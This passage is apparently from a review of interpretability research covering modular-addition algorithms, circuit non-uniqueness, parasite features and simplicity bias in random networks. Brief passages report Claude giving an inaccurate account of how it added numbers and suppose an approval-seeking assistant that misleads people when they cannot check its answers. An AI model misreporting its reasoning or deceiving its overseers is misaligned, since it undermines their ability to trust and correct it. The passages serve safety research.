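Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds, and all five networks used the same algorithm but different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. They also examined 27 other networks that generalised, varying the amount of training data, the number of layers, the modulus and the type of penalty on complexity. These networks used between two and nine frequencies. They concluded that every network that had weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm, though the cosine formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance in one network's scores, compared with 99 per cent in another's.

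In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the same idea extends to other tasks. Modular addition is an example of a **group**, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them in a way that can always be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

In their proposed algorithm, matrices (square grids of numbers) replace the angles. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them to get the matrix for the combination *ab*. For each candidate answer *c*, it multiplies this result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is twice Nanda's score.

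Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that all of them used the algorithm. But most groups have several sets of matrices that would work, and the networks differed in which they learned. Another 50 networks, trained on the rearrangements of five objects and differing only in seed, varied in both which sets they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share general principles but not the details.

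Later work cast doubt even on the shared principle. Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions, and found that they worked by sorting the rearrangements into subsets called cosets. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat this as refuting the matrix account. Chughtai and colleagues had supported that account with careful ablations, so it seems that more than one explanation can pass such tests.

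### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition itself also became disputed. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda's algorithm the clock, and described networks that seemed to use a different one, the pizza. A pizza network does not add the two angles. It takes the point halfway between *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) · ( cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2) )

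All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. The score for each answer *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The pizza score is the clock's score multiplied by a number that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are on the circle. If they are on opposite sides, their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet, so it doesn't show which slice is right. The network uses several circles to avoid this, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One pizza network got 32.8 per cent of questions right with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three, while the full network got them all right.

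To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. They varied the networks' width from 32 to 512, the number of layers from one to four, and the attention rate, which runs from 0, where the network gives every position the same attention, to 1, where attention works normally. The project used 226 GPU-days of computing. Networks with a low attention rate tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with a high rate the clock algorithm, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock.

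This comparison covers only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, 34.31 per cent had embeddings that formed clean circles. For networks with two, three and four layers, the figures were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent. Zhong and colleagues plot the individual runs but do not give their number or the fraction that learned each algorithm. The networks without clean circles may still have used sines and cosines, because the test is strict and a network that mixed two frequencies could fail it. Some had embeddings that formed lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

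McCracken and colleagues think that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to work out a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. Addition modulo a prime like 113 does not break down into smaller problems so neatly, but each frequency raises the scores of a set of regularly spaced answers, and the right answer is the only one that belongs to every set.

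The experiments used transformers and plain networks without attention, with one to four layers and many combinations of hyperparameters. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons' inputs with such waves usually left the accuracy unchanged, although the deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

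McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network with modulus *n* uses *m* frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every rival by more than δ*m*, as long as

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For *n* = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.4. If the modulus is ten times larger, six are enough. The number of frequencies in the trained networks grew similarly slowly with the modulus. This explains why networks can work with only a few frequencies, but nobody has explained why one-layer networks without a trainable embedding learn every available frequency, which is about half the modulus.

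Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock does not arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, according to their appendix (the main text gives 703 altogether), and recorded which inputs made each neuron most active. Whether attention was normal or constant, most neurons were most active when *a* and *b* were nearly equal, which is supposed to indicate the pizza algorithm. They also examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the flat disc expected from the pizza algorithm. Only networks that kept the two embeddings side by side, without adding or averaging them, were clearly different. Their first-layer inputs formed the surface of a doughnut, which becomes the disc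 when flattened in the right way.

Part of this disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined what goes into the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues mostly examined how the final scores depend on the inputs, which does differ between the two kinds of network. Both accounts include the circles, the small number of frequencies and a final score based on cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). They differ on how the network gets from the separate angles to their sum. The dispute is still a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand large models completely, because this is one of the most closely studied toy models and researchers knew the mathematics of the task before they began.

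There is better evidence that the waves themselves come from the task rather than from one training method. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trained a network by a method other than ordinary gradient descent, and its weights also formed waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and similar waves in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that cosine weights of almost any frequency will solve the task if the network is wide enough. But *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that square waves, which jump between two values, would also work, so perfect accuracy does not show which shape a network has learned.

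### Addition in language models

Language models must add ordinary numbers, which do not start again at 113, and they learn to do it from text, along with everything else. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) nevertheless found waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, after further training on addition. Slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer, while fast ones gave details such as whether it was odd or even (addition modulo 2). Ablations confirmed that the model relied on both. A model of the same design trained only on addition used just the slow waves and made more mistakes.

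*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) looked for the clock algorithm from Nanda and colleagues in three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. All three represented numbers as a kind of helix, the shape of a spring. Circles recorded a number's position in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line recorded its size. In GPT-J, the model it examined most closely, the neurons in layers 14 to 18 turned the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, and those in layers 19 to 27 used the new helix to produce the answer.

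This is good evidence of transfer, though stronger for the circles than for the clock. The paper's main evidence for the clock is that the models build a helix for *a* + *b*, but a pizza network also ends up with a circular representation of *a* + *b*. The toy model's frequencies did not transfer. They varied with the seed, while the language models' cycles reflect the way people write numbers in tens.

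Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, without assuming that it would use trigonometry. They built a partial copy of the model from components that are easier to interpret and traced how each component influenced the next, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another, which resembled a memorised table, found its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues reported the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in 2025. They describe a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5.

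This resembles the toy model in some ways. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, and a component that responds to every number ending in 6 repeats every ten numbers, as a wave would. But the toy model rotates around a circle instead of looking up 6 and 9 in a table, and it doesn't need to estimate size. The work on GPT-2-XL, which found separate mechanisms for size and for remainders, is a closer match.

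Language models may not use the toy algorithm even when the task is modular. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an experiment by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model uses the same base-10 mechanism as for ordinary sums instead of adding on a circle of 12. It does the same for days of the week and hours of the day.

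The toy work helped researchers find these structures but probably wasn't essential. Because of it, they knew to look for circles. Anthropic's method would have found the last-digit components anyway, because it does not depend on a good guess. That method also produced the result most clearly relevant to safety. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, when Claude was asked how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation did not match its internal computation. A network that only outputs sums could not have shown such a mismatch, because it cannot explain how it got them.

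### Attempts to speed up training

Hobbhahn suggested that an explanation of grokking might one day help speed up training, and at least on toy tasks it has. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the Fourier account to redesign the network so that memorising is harder. One change limits the size of the network's internal vectors, so that they carry information mainly in their directions. Another makes the network ignore the order of its two inputs. Both are meant to let it skip the long memorising phase on addition modulo 113.

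The paper also tests multiplication modulo 113, to see whether the acceleration extends beyond addition. This is a smaller step than it sounds, because multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 113 has exactly the same structure as addition modulo 112. The same waves therefore solve it.

This would be hard to do for a commercial model. The redesign works because researchers already know which algorithm the network should learn, but nobody has a similar description of how to write an essay or fix a computer program. The delay it removes may also be uncommon outside small datasets. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the questions generalised immediately. A network trained on new examples of five-digit addition at every step showed no delay either, because questions almost never repeated and it had little chance to memorise them.

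The findings about language models seem more likely to have a practical use. A developer who knows that a model represents numbers with cycles of 10 and 100 could supply those cycles from the start, so the model would not have to learn them. This might make its arithmetic more accurate or reduce how many examples it needs. The commercial value would probably be small, since a language model that can run code can already use a calculator.

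## Listing every explanation of a tiny network

The clock and the pizza are two explanations of modular addition that researchers happened to think of, and nobody knows how many others would fit the same networks. If a network is small enough, researchers can find out by listing every candidate explanation and checking each one. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute XOR and similar functions, to see whether only one explanation meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability.

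Statisticians call a quantity **identifiable** if perfect data would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux and colleagues had almost perfect data, because they could run the network on every input and change any part of it, yet thousands of explanations remained. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) had already described the existence of multiple circuits for one behaviour as perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, but it did not count them.

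### How to test an explanation

Méloux and colleagues relied on three tests, which are easiest to follow on a network even smaller than theirs. Suppose that a network has two inputs and two middle neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 1 and turns a negative result into zero. The output is the first activation minus twice the second, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1. This network computes XOR:

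| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

**Circuit error** is the share of inputs on which a circuit's answer differs from the whole network's, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. Removing the second neuron leaves a circuit that outputs 2 for the inputs 1 and 1, which counts as 1, while the whole network's answer is 0. The other three answers stay the same, so the circuit error is 25 per cent.

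A **consistent mapping** interprets a circuit as a set of logic gates. It translates each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that every neuron's translated value follows from the translated values of the neurons that feed it. If every activation above zero becomes 1, the first neuron is an OR gate and the second is an AND gate. The output is 1 when the first is 1 and the second is 0, so this mapping is consistent. If only an activation of 2 becomes 1 in the first neuron, both neurons are AND gates. They then have the same values for the inputs 0, 0 as for 0, 1, but the network's outputs differ, so that mapping is inconsistent.

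Even this network has more than one consistent mapping. Reading the second neuron's zero as 1, and its one as 0, turns it from AND into NAND, the opposite of AND. The output is then the AND of the two neurons.

**Interchange intervention accuracy** measures whether a network follows a proposed algorithm step by step. Suppose the algorithm computes *A*, the OR of the inputs, and *B*, their AND, then outputs 1 if *A* is 1 and *B* is 0. To test whether the second neuron stores *B*, a researcher runs the network on 1, 0 but gives that neuron the activation it would have on 1, 1. The network's output falls from 1 to −1, which counts as 0. Making the same swap in the algorithm changes *B* from 0 to 1 and the output from 1 to 0, so the network and the algorithm agree. The accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree. Here they agree for all 16 pairs of inputs, so it is 100 per cent.

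### The four searches

Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out. Méloux and colleagues did both, searching for circuits, interpretations of each circuit, algorithms that fit the network, and the different ways of mapping each algorithm onto it.

In a network with two middle layers of three neurons, the researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from algorithms and looked for matches in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy and were minimal, meaning they included no more of the network than they needed.

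These totals probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because some interpretations may differ only in their labels, as the AND and NAND readings do. But relabelling cannot explain why there are 85 different circuits, or why more than one algorithm fits.

Networks with wider middle layers had far more explanations. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number that started from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit-based counts are lower bounds because the search left out the densest circuits.

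Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the same neurons are then used for several gates, so fewer of them can be left out or reinterpreted. Méloux and colleagues also studied a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. It was too large for them to list every explanation, but one part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

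### Why the method does not scale

An ordinary search stops when it finds a good circuit, so it cannot show how many others work as well. Random sampling would not have helped much either, because a sample of 1,000 from the main network's 262,144 combinations would probably include none of the 85 perfect circuits. Full enumeration also rules out a faulty search method as the source of the conflicting explanations.

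Larger networks have far too many combinations to list, and even a method that finds the best circuit without checking them all may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of this search problem are NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a very widely held belief in computer science is wrong. One of the simplest versions is to find a circuit that has no more than a given number of neurons and matches the network's answer on a single input.

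The problem remains difficult even when the network is shallow or an approximation is acceptable, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one or a method that occasionally fails. These results concern the worst case, so some networks could be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think existing experiments suggest real problems are at least as hard. The proofs cover networks without attention, and such networks also make up a large part of every transformer.

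Researchers can quickly find a **quasi-minimal** circuit, which meets a weaker requirement: it reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component known to be essential, but the rest may be unnecessary. To find one, a researcher puts the components in order and uses binary search to locate a point where removing one more would break the behaviour. This takes about 10 checks for a thousand components and 20 for a million. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) partly avoids the problem by giving every connection a score instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit.

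### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a network. On this view, having 85 good circuits is no worse than having 85 good maps of a city. The reply works well for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, but less well for a language model. Two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested prompt may give different predictions on untested prompts, which are often the ones that interest safety researchers most.

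For people who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, or a framework by Vilas and colleagues in which an explanation has to pass several complementary kinds of test. One obvious criterion is to prefer smaller circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality, and illustrate them with a toy network whose six components compute

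*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂

where ⊕ means XOR. The network combines all six with XOR, and everything cancels except *x*₂. There are 64 possible sets of components, few enough to check by hand:

- Sixteen sets always give the right answer. All of them are quasi-minimal, because each has at least one component whose removal breaks it.
- Eight are locally minimal, which means that removing any single component breaks them.
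- Five are subset-minimal, which means that removing any group of components breaks them.
- One is cardinally minimal, meaning that no correct set has fewer components. It contains only the first component, *x*₂.

The strictest grade leaves one circuit here, but in other networks several circuits could tie for smallest. Finding the smallest circuit is also the kind of problem that Adolfi and colleagues showed to be intractable. Even a unique smallest circuit may not describe what the network does. This network computes all six components and cancels five of them, and an explanation of only the first component leaves that out.

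Hadad and colleagues also require a circuit to match the network over a continuous range of inputs instead of a sample. Their software joins the circuit to a copy of the network, and a verification program then proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. In their tests on image models, tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different problem, that the discovered circuit can change when researchers define the behaviour with a different set of examples. Both kinds of guarantee remove fragile explanations, but more than one robust explanation may remain.

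### Mappings that are too flexible

Interchange interventions seem to be a stricter test than circuit error because they check the steps of a computation as well as its result. How strict they are depends on which mappings researchers can use between the algorithm's variables and the network. A variable might correspond to a few neurons or to a pattern spread across many, so researchers often train a mapping that transforms the activations before the swap.

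If the mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes, passing the test means very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. In their experiments, even networks that could not do the task passed.

One of their tasks was indirect object identification, where a model reads something like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". Untrained language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. The mapping was itself a neural network, and it evidently performed the computation that the language model could not. The result shows that researchers need some independent reason to think that a network stores information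 in the form their mapping assumes. It does not discredit every use of the test, because simpler, linear mappings came close to perfect only on a fully trained model.

Linear mappings have a problem too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds pairs of two-digit numbers, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy. A plausible algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry a one. Using a linear mapping, they found a feature in the model that seemed to be this variable. When they switched it off while the model added 27 and 64, the answer changed from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

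But the mapping had joined two separate patterns of activation. One distinguished sums that need a carry from sums that do not, and the other pushed the answer up or down by ten. Swapping the first pattern between sums changed the second, although the model did not normally connect them. Removing both lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it hardly seemed to need them for addition, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated. They call such a false variable a parasite feature, and they created a deliberately absurd one in Pythia-1B, where the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

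This fault differs from the one Méloux and colleagues found. An explanation could be the only one to pass the test and still be a parasite, so making explanations unique would not ensure that they are true.

### Rival circuits in language models

Toy networks might have unusually many explanations, because a network that only computes XOR has far more neurons than it needs, whereas a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks. In the experiments on logic gates, networks with several tasks did have fewer explanations, but wider networks had more. Language models are also much wider than toy networks, so only tests on them can show which effect is stronger.

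The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could perform indirect object identification when every other connection was set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits got every answer right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of their combined connections. This overlap was very small, though greater than the roughly 46 connections that two random sets of those sizes would share.

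They then ran the search 20 times without the penalty. The circuits averaged 99.95 per cent accuracy. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them. With the penalty, only 11 did. The shared connections are the main reason to doubt that the circuits are completely different. A circuit made of just 11 shared connections was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and a circuit made of three of those, which form a path from the input to the output, was right 86.7 per cent of the time.

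Chen and colleagues argue that even this small core is not essential. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher. But removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent, which suggests that the model relies on them heavily. The search found good circuits without any of the three only when each circuit had to handle just one of the two possible orders of the names. GPT-2 has no unique circuit for the task, but its many circuits may be variations on a much smaller shared mechanism.

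In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for a shared mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and they varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from those found with common ones, and repeated searches with the same kind of token also found different circuits.

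The circuits nevertheless worked on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also showed no sign of separate mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

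This is a good partial reply to Méloux and colleagues. Different circuits need not be rival explanations, because a search may have to choose arbitrarily between connections that do the same job. But the reply does not cover multiple interpretations of a single circuit, or several algorithms that fit the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. It keeps every connection leaving a selected component, not just the selected connections, which can make the circuit's accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher.

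Researchers can do a full enumeration in a language model if they first narrow the search to a few neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this with two-step questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. When the neurons were set to the activations they had on the first step alone, the model often answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". This never happened with 12 random neurons.

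All 12 neurons were rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, four were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. The search covered only 12 of many thousands of neurons, so there may be other sufficient sets outside the group.

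Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between these groups after seeing some of the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, explanations of confident answers may be less arbitrary than results from the toy networks suggest.

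In a separate experiment, he found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and he found no evidence that they stored anything about a particular capital. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports the related difficulty that circuits made of large components look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons change from one example to the next.

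### A warning for auditors

Méloux and colleagues found several valid circuits in networks small enough to draw, and later researchers found the same in language models from several families, with up to 1.7 billion weights, though none were frontier systems. The exact counts do not carry over to larger models, which may have fewer genuinely different valid circuits than the toy networks did, but a researcher who finds one circuit in a large model can no longer assume that it is the only one.

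This matters most when someone uses an explanation as evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and shows that it works on a thousand prompts. Another circuit might produce the same refusals but respond differently to an unusual prompt. The auditor could repeat the search with different seeds and examples, deliberately look for a second circuit, and test the explanation on a model with random weights. These checks require far less computation than full enumeration. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks of relying on interpretability for safety, and the work on XOR is a concrete example of how it can arise.

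This work offers little to someone who wants to build a stronger model. Adolfi and colleagues do mention pruning networks for efficiency and improving architectures among the possible uses of interpretability. But a GPT-2 circuit with 4 per cent of the model's connections is too limited to serve as a cheaper model, because it can only choose between two names and a company would need its pruned model to keep nearly all of its abilities. The enumeration is even less useful to an engineer. The answer to plex's question, "Who will cite my work?", is also reassuring, because the follow-up papers by Sutter, Chen, Yavuz, Hadad and their colleagues are all about finding or judging explanations.

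## Training by random guessing

Just as one network can have many valid explanations, one set of training examples can have many networks that fit it. When a network has far more weights than there are examples, countless settings of the weights will get every example right, and many of them will do badly on anything new. Gradient descent nevertheless tends to find settings that generalise. To learn how much of the credit it deserves, some researchers train networks without it, by a method known as guess-and-check:

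1. Choose every weight at random.
2. Run the network on all the training examples.
3. Keep the network if it gets them all right. Otherwise discard it and start again.

Guess-and-check makes no use of earlier guesses, so it is hopeless for practical use but useful as a comparison with gradient descent. It favours one network that fits the training data over another only if random weights produce the first more often, which depends almost entirely on the architecture (the network's size and how its parts connect). If guessed networks generalise as well as trained ones, the architecture is responsible, whereas worse results mean that gradient descent must be contributing something.

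If a random network fits the examples with probability *p*, the expected number of tries is 1/*p*. A network that answers *n* yes-or-no questions by chance gets all *n* right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so 32 examples take about 4.3 billion tries. At a million tries per second, that is a little over an hour. Each further example doubles the time, so 64 examples would take more than 500,000 years. With ten possible answers instead of two, each example multiplies the time by ten.

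Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that random networks often give the same answer to every input, which can make them worse than chance on a small training set. The number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the size of the training set, and Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 examples.

### Why alignment researchers care which solution training finds

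A model's training data may fit more than one goal. Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding answers that people approve of. One possible network tries to help people, while another only tries to win their approval and would mislead them whenever they could not check its answers. If the two behave identically throughout training, they fit the data equally well, and which one training produces depends on the architecture, the training method and luck.

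One argument for pessimism is that many more unintended goals than intended ones seem to produce good behaviour in training, so training will probably find an unintended one. This argument assumes that all the solutions are equally likely. Experiments with random networks can test that assumption in a harmless setting, where the "unintended" solution is a network that classifies its training images correctly but gets new ones wrong.

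### Random networks favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single yes-or-no output. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, functions that it might compute. They drew up to ten billion random settings of its weights. Had every function been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice, but some turned up again and again. The probability of the *r*-th most common function was close to

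1 / (*r* · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89*r*)

By this formula, more than 1 per cent of random networks compute the single most common function.

The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could describe their outputs briefly. This tendency is **simplicity bias**. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect it to a general bound on the probability of a function *f* with approximate complexity *K*(*f*):

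*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*·*K*(*f*) + *b*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function, so each extra unit of complexity lowers the bound by the same factor.

Simplicity bias would help guess-and-check to generalise, by an argument that Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) summarise in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Suppose that a random network computes exactly the right function with probability *p*. A function that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs passes *n* random examples with probability no higher than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that guess-and-check ends with such a bad function is therefore at most

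(1 − ε)ⁿ / *p*

If the right function is simple enough that *p* is 1 in 1,000, training on 100 examples leaves a less than 3 per cent chance of an error rate of 10 per cent or more. If *p* is 1 in 10³⁰, keeping the chance that low takes about 690 examples.

The argument works only when the right function is simple, and the seven-input network generalised badly when its target was complex. The argument is also not especially reassuring about goals, since winning approval might be a simpler goal than helping people.

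Valle Pérez and colleagues applied their results to ordinary training by assuming that gradient descent, like guess-and-check, picks almost uniformly from the networks that fit the training data. Most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training a network up to a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual batch-by-batch form of gradient descent.) They gave the network 10,000 training images and recorded its answers on 100 new ones. The network could in principle give any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers to those 100 images while still fitting the training data. Guessing weights was infeasible with so many training examples, so they used a mathematical approximation, exact for infinitely wide networks, to calculate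 how often random networks that fit the data would give each set of answers.

The two methods agreed closely. Under both, a few tens of answer sets made up 90 per cent of the probability. The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for the approximation to random sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and that the training method makes smaller differences.

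This is a serious problem for the simple counting argument. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ of the possible answer sets contain at most three mistakes, yet both methods usually found one. Estimating how likely an unintended goal is therefore requires weighting each solution by how often random weights or training would produce it, and nobody knows how to do that for goals.

### The volume hypothesis

An approximation for infinitely wide networks might not hold for real ones, so Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested guessing directly in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They repeatedly drew weights at random for LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights in their version, until it could separate two kinds of image in a training set of 2 to 32 examples. The same network could fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the guessed networks did about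 as well on the test as trained ones.

Chiang and colleagues explained this with the **volume hypothesis**. If each weight is a coordinate, every possible network is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. According to the hypothesis, good solutions fill much more of this space than bad ones, so any method that finds a solution will probably find a good one.

*Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides about the work, explains that the researchers compared guessed and trained networks only when the two had similar losses, and that SGD would otherwise do "much much better". They had to rescale the weights before comparing losses, because doubling the weights in one layer of such a network doubles its outputs without changing any of its answers.

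Peleg and Hein found a more basic fault. Chiang and colleagues started gradient descent from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein obtained 2,000 networks by gradient descent and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, the trained networks classified 83.6 per cent of test images correctly and the guessed ones 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3 per cent. The guessed networks did not improve, because the scale of the weights does not affect their answers.

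They also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly, and it improved almost all of them. So with so few examples, the best solutions fill only a small part of the space, but gradient descent still finds them.

Changing the size of the networks helped to separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the architecture. Widening the networks improved the trained ones but not the guessed ones, so that benefit came from gradient descent. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse and the trained ones worse or no better, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture.

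The effects of architecture and gradient descent are not fully separate. *Thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works*, a post on LessWrong, describes much of deep learning as fiddling with architectures and hyperparameters to make networks trainable at all. People have kept the architectures that suit gradient descent, so an advantage that comes from the architecture today may be partly due to that selection.

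### More data and the opposite result

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the volumes with methods from molecular simulation in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. Physicists define entropy as the logarithm of the number of ways a system can be in a given condition. Here it is the logarithm of the volume of weights that give a particular training loss and test score. Zhang had earlier tried the idea in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), on a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. He found that the typical network that fitted the data also scored very well on the test. It did better with more layers, whereas Peleg and Hein later found the opposite.

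In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues report that across four tasks, networks from the largest regions generally did better than those that gradient descent found. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and on one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

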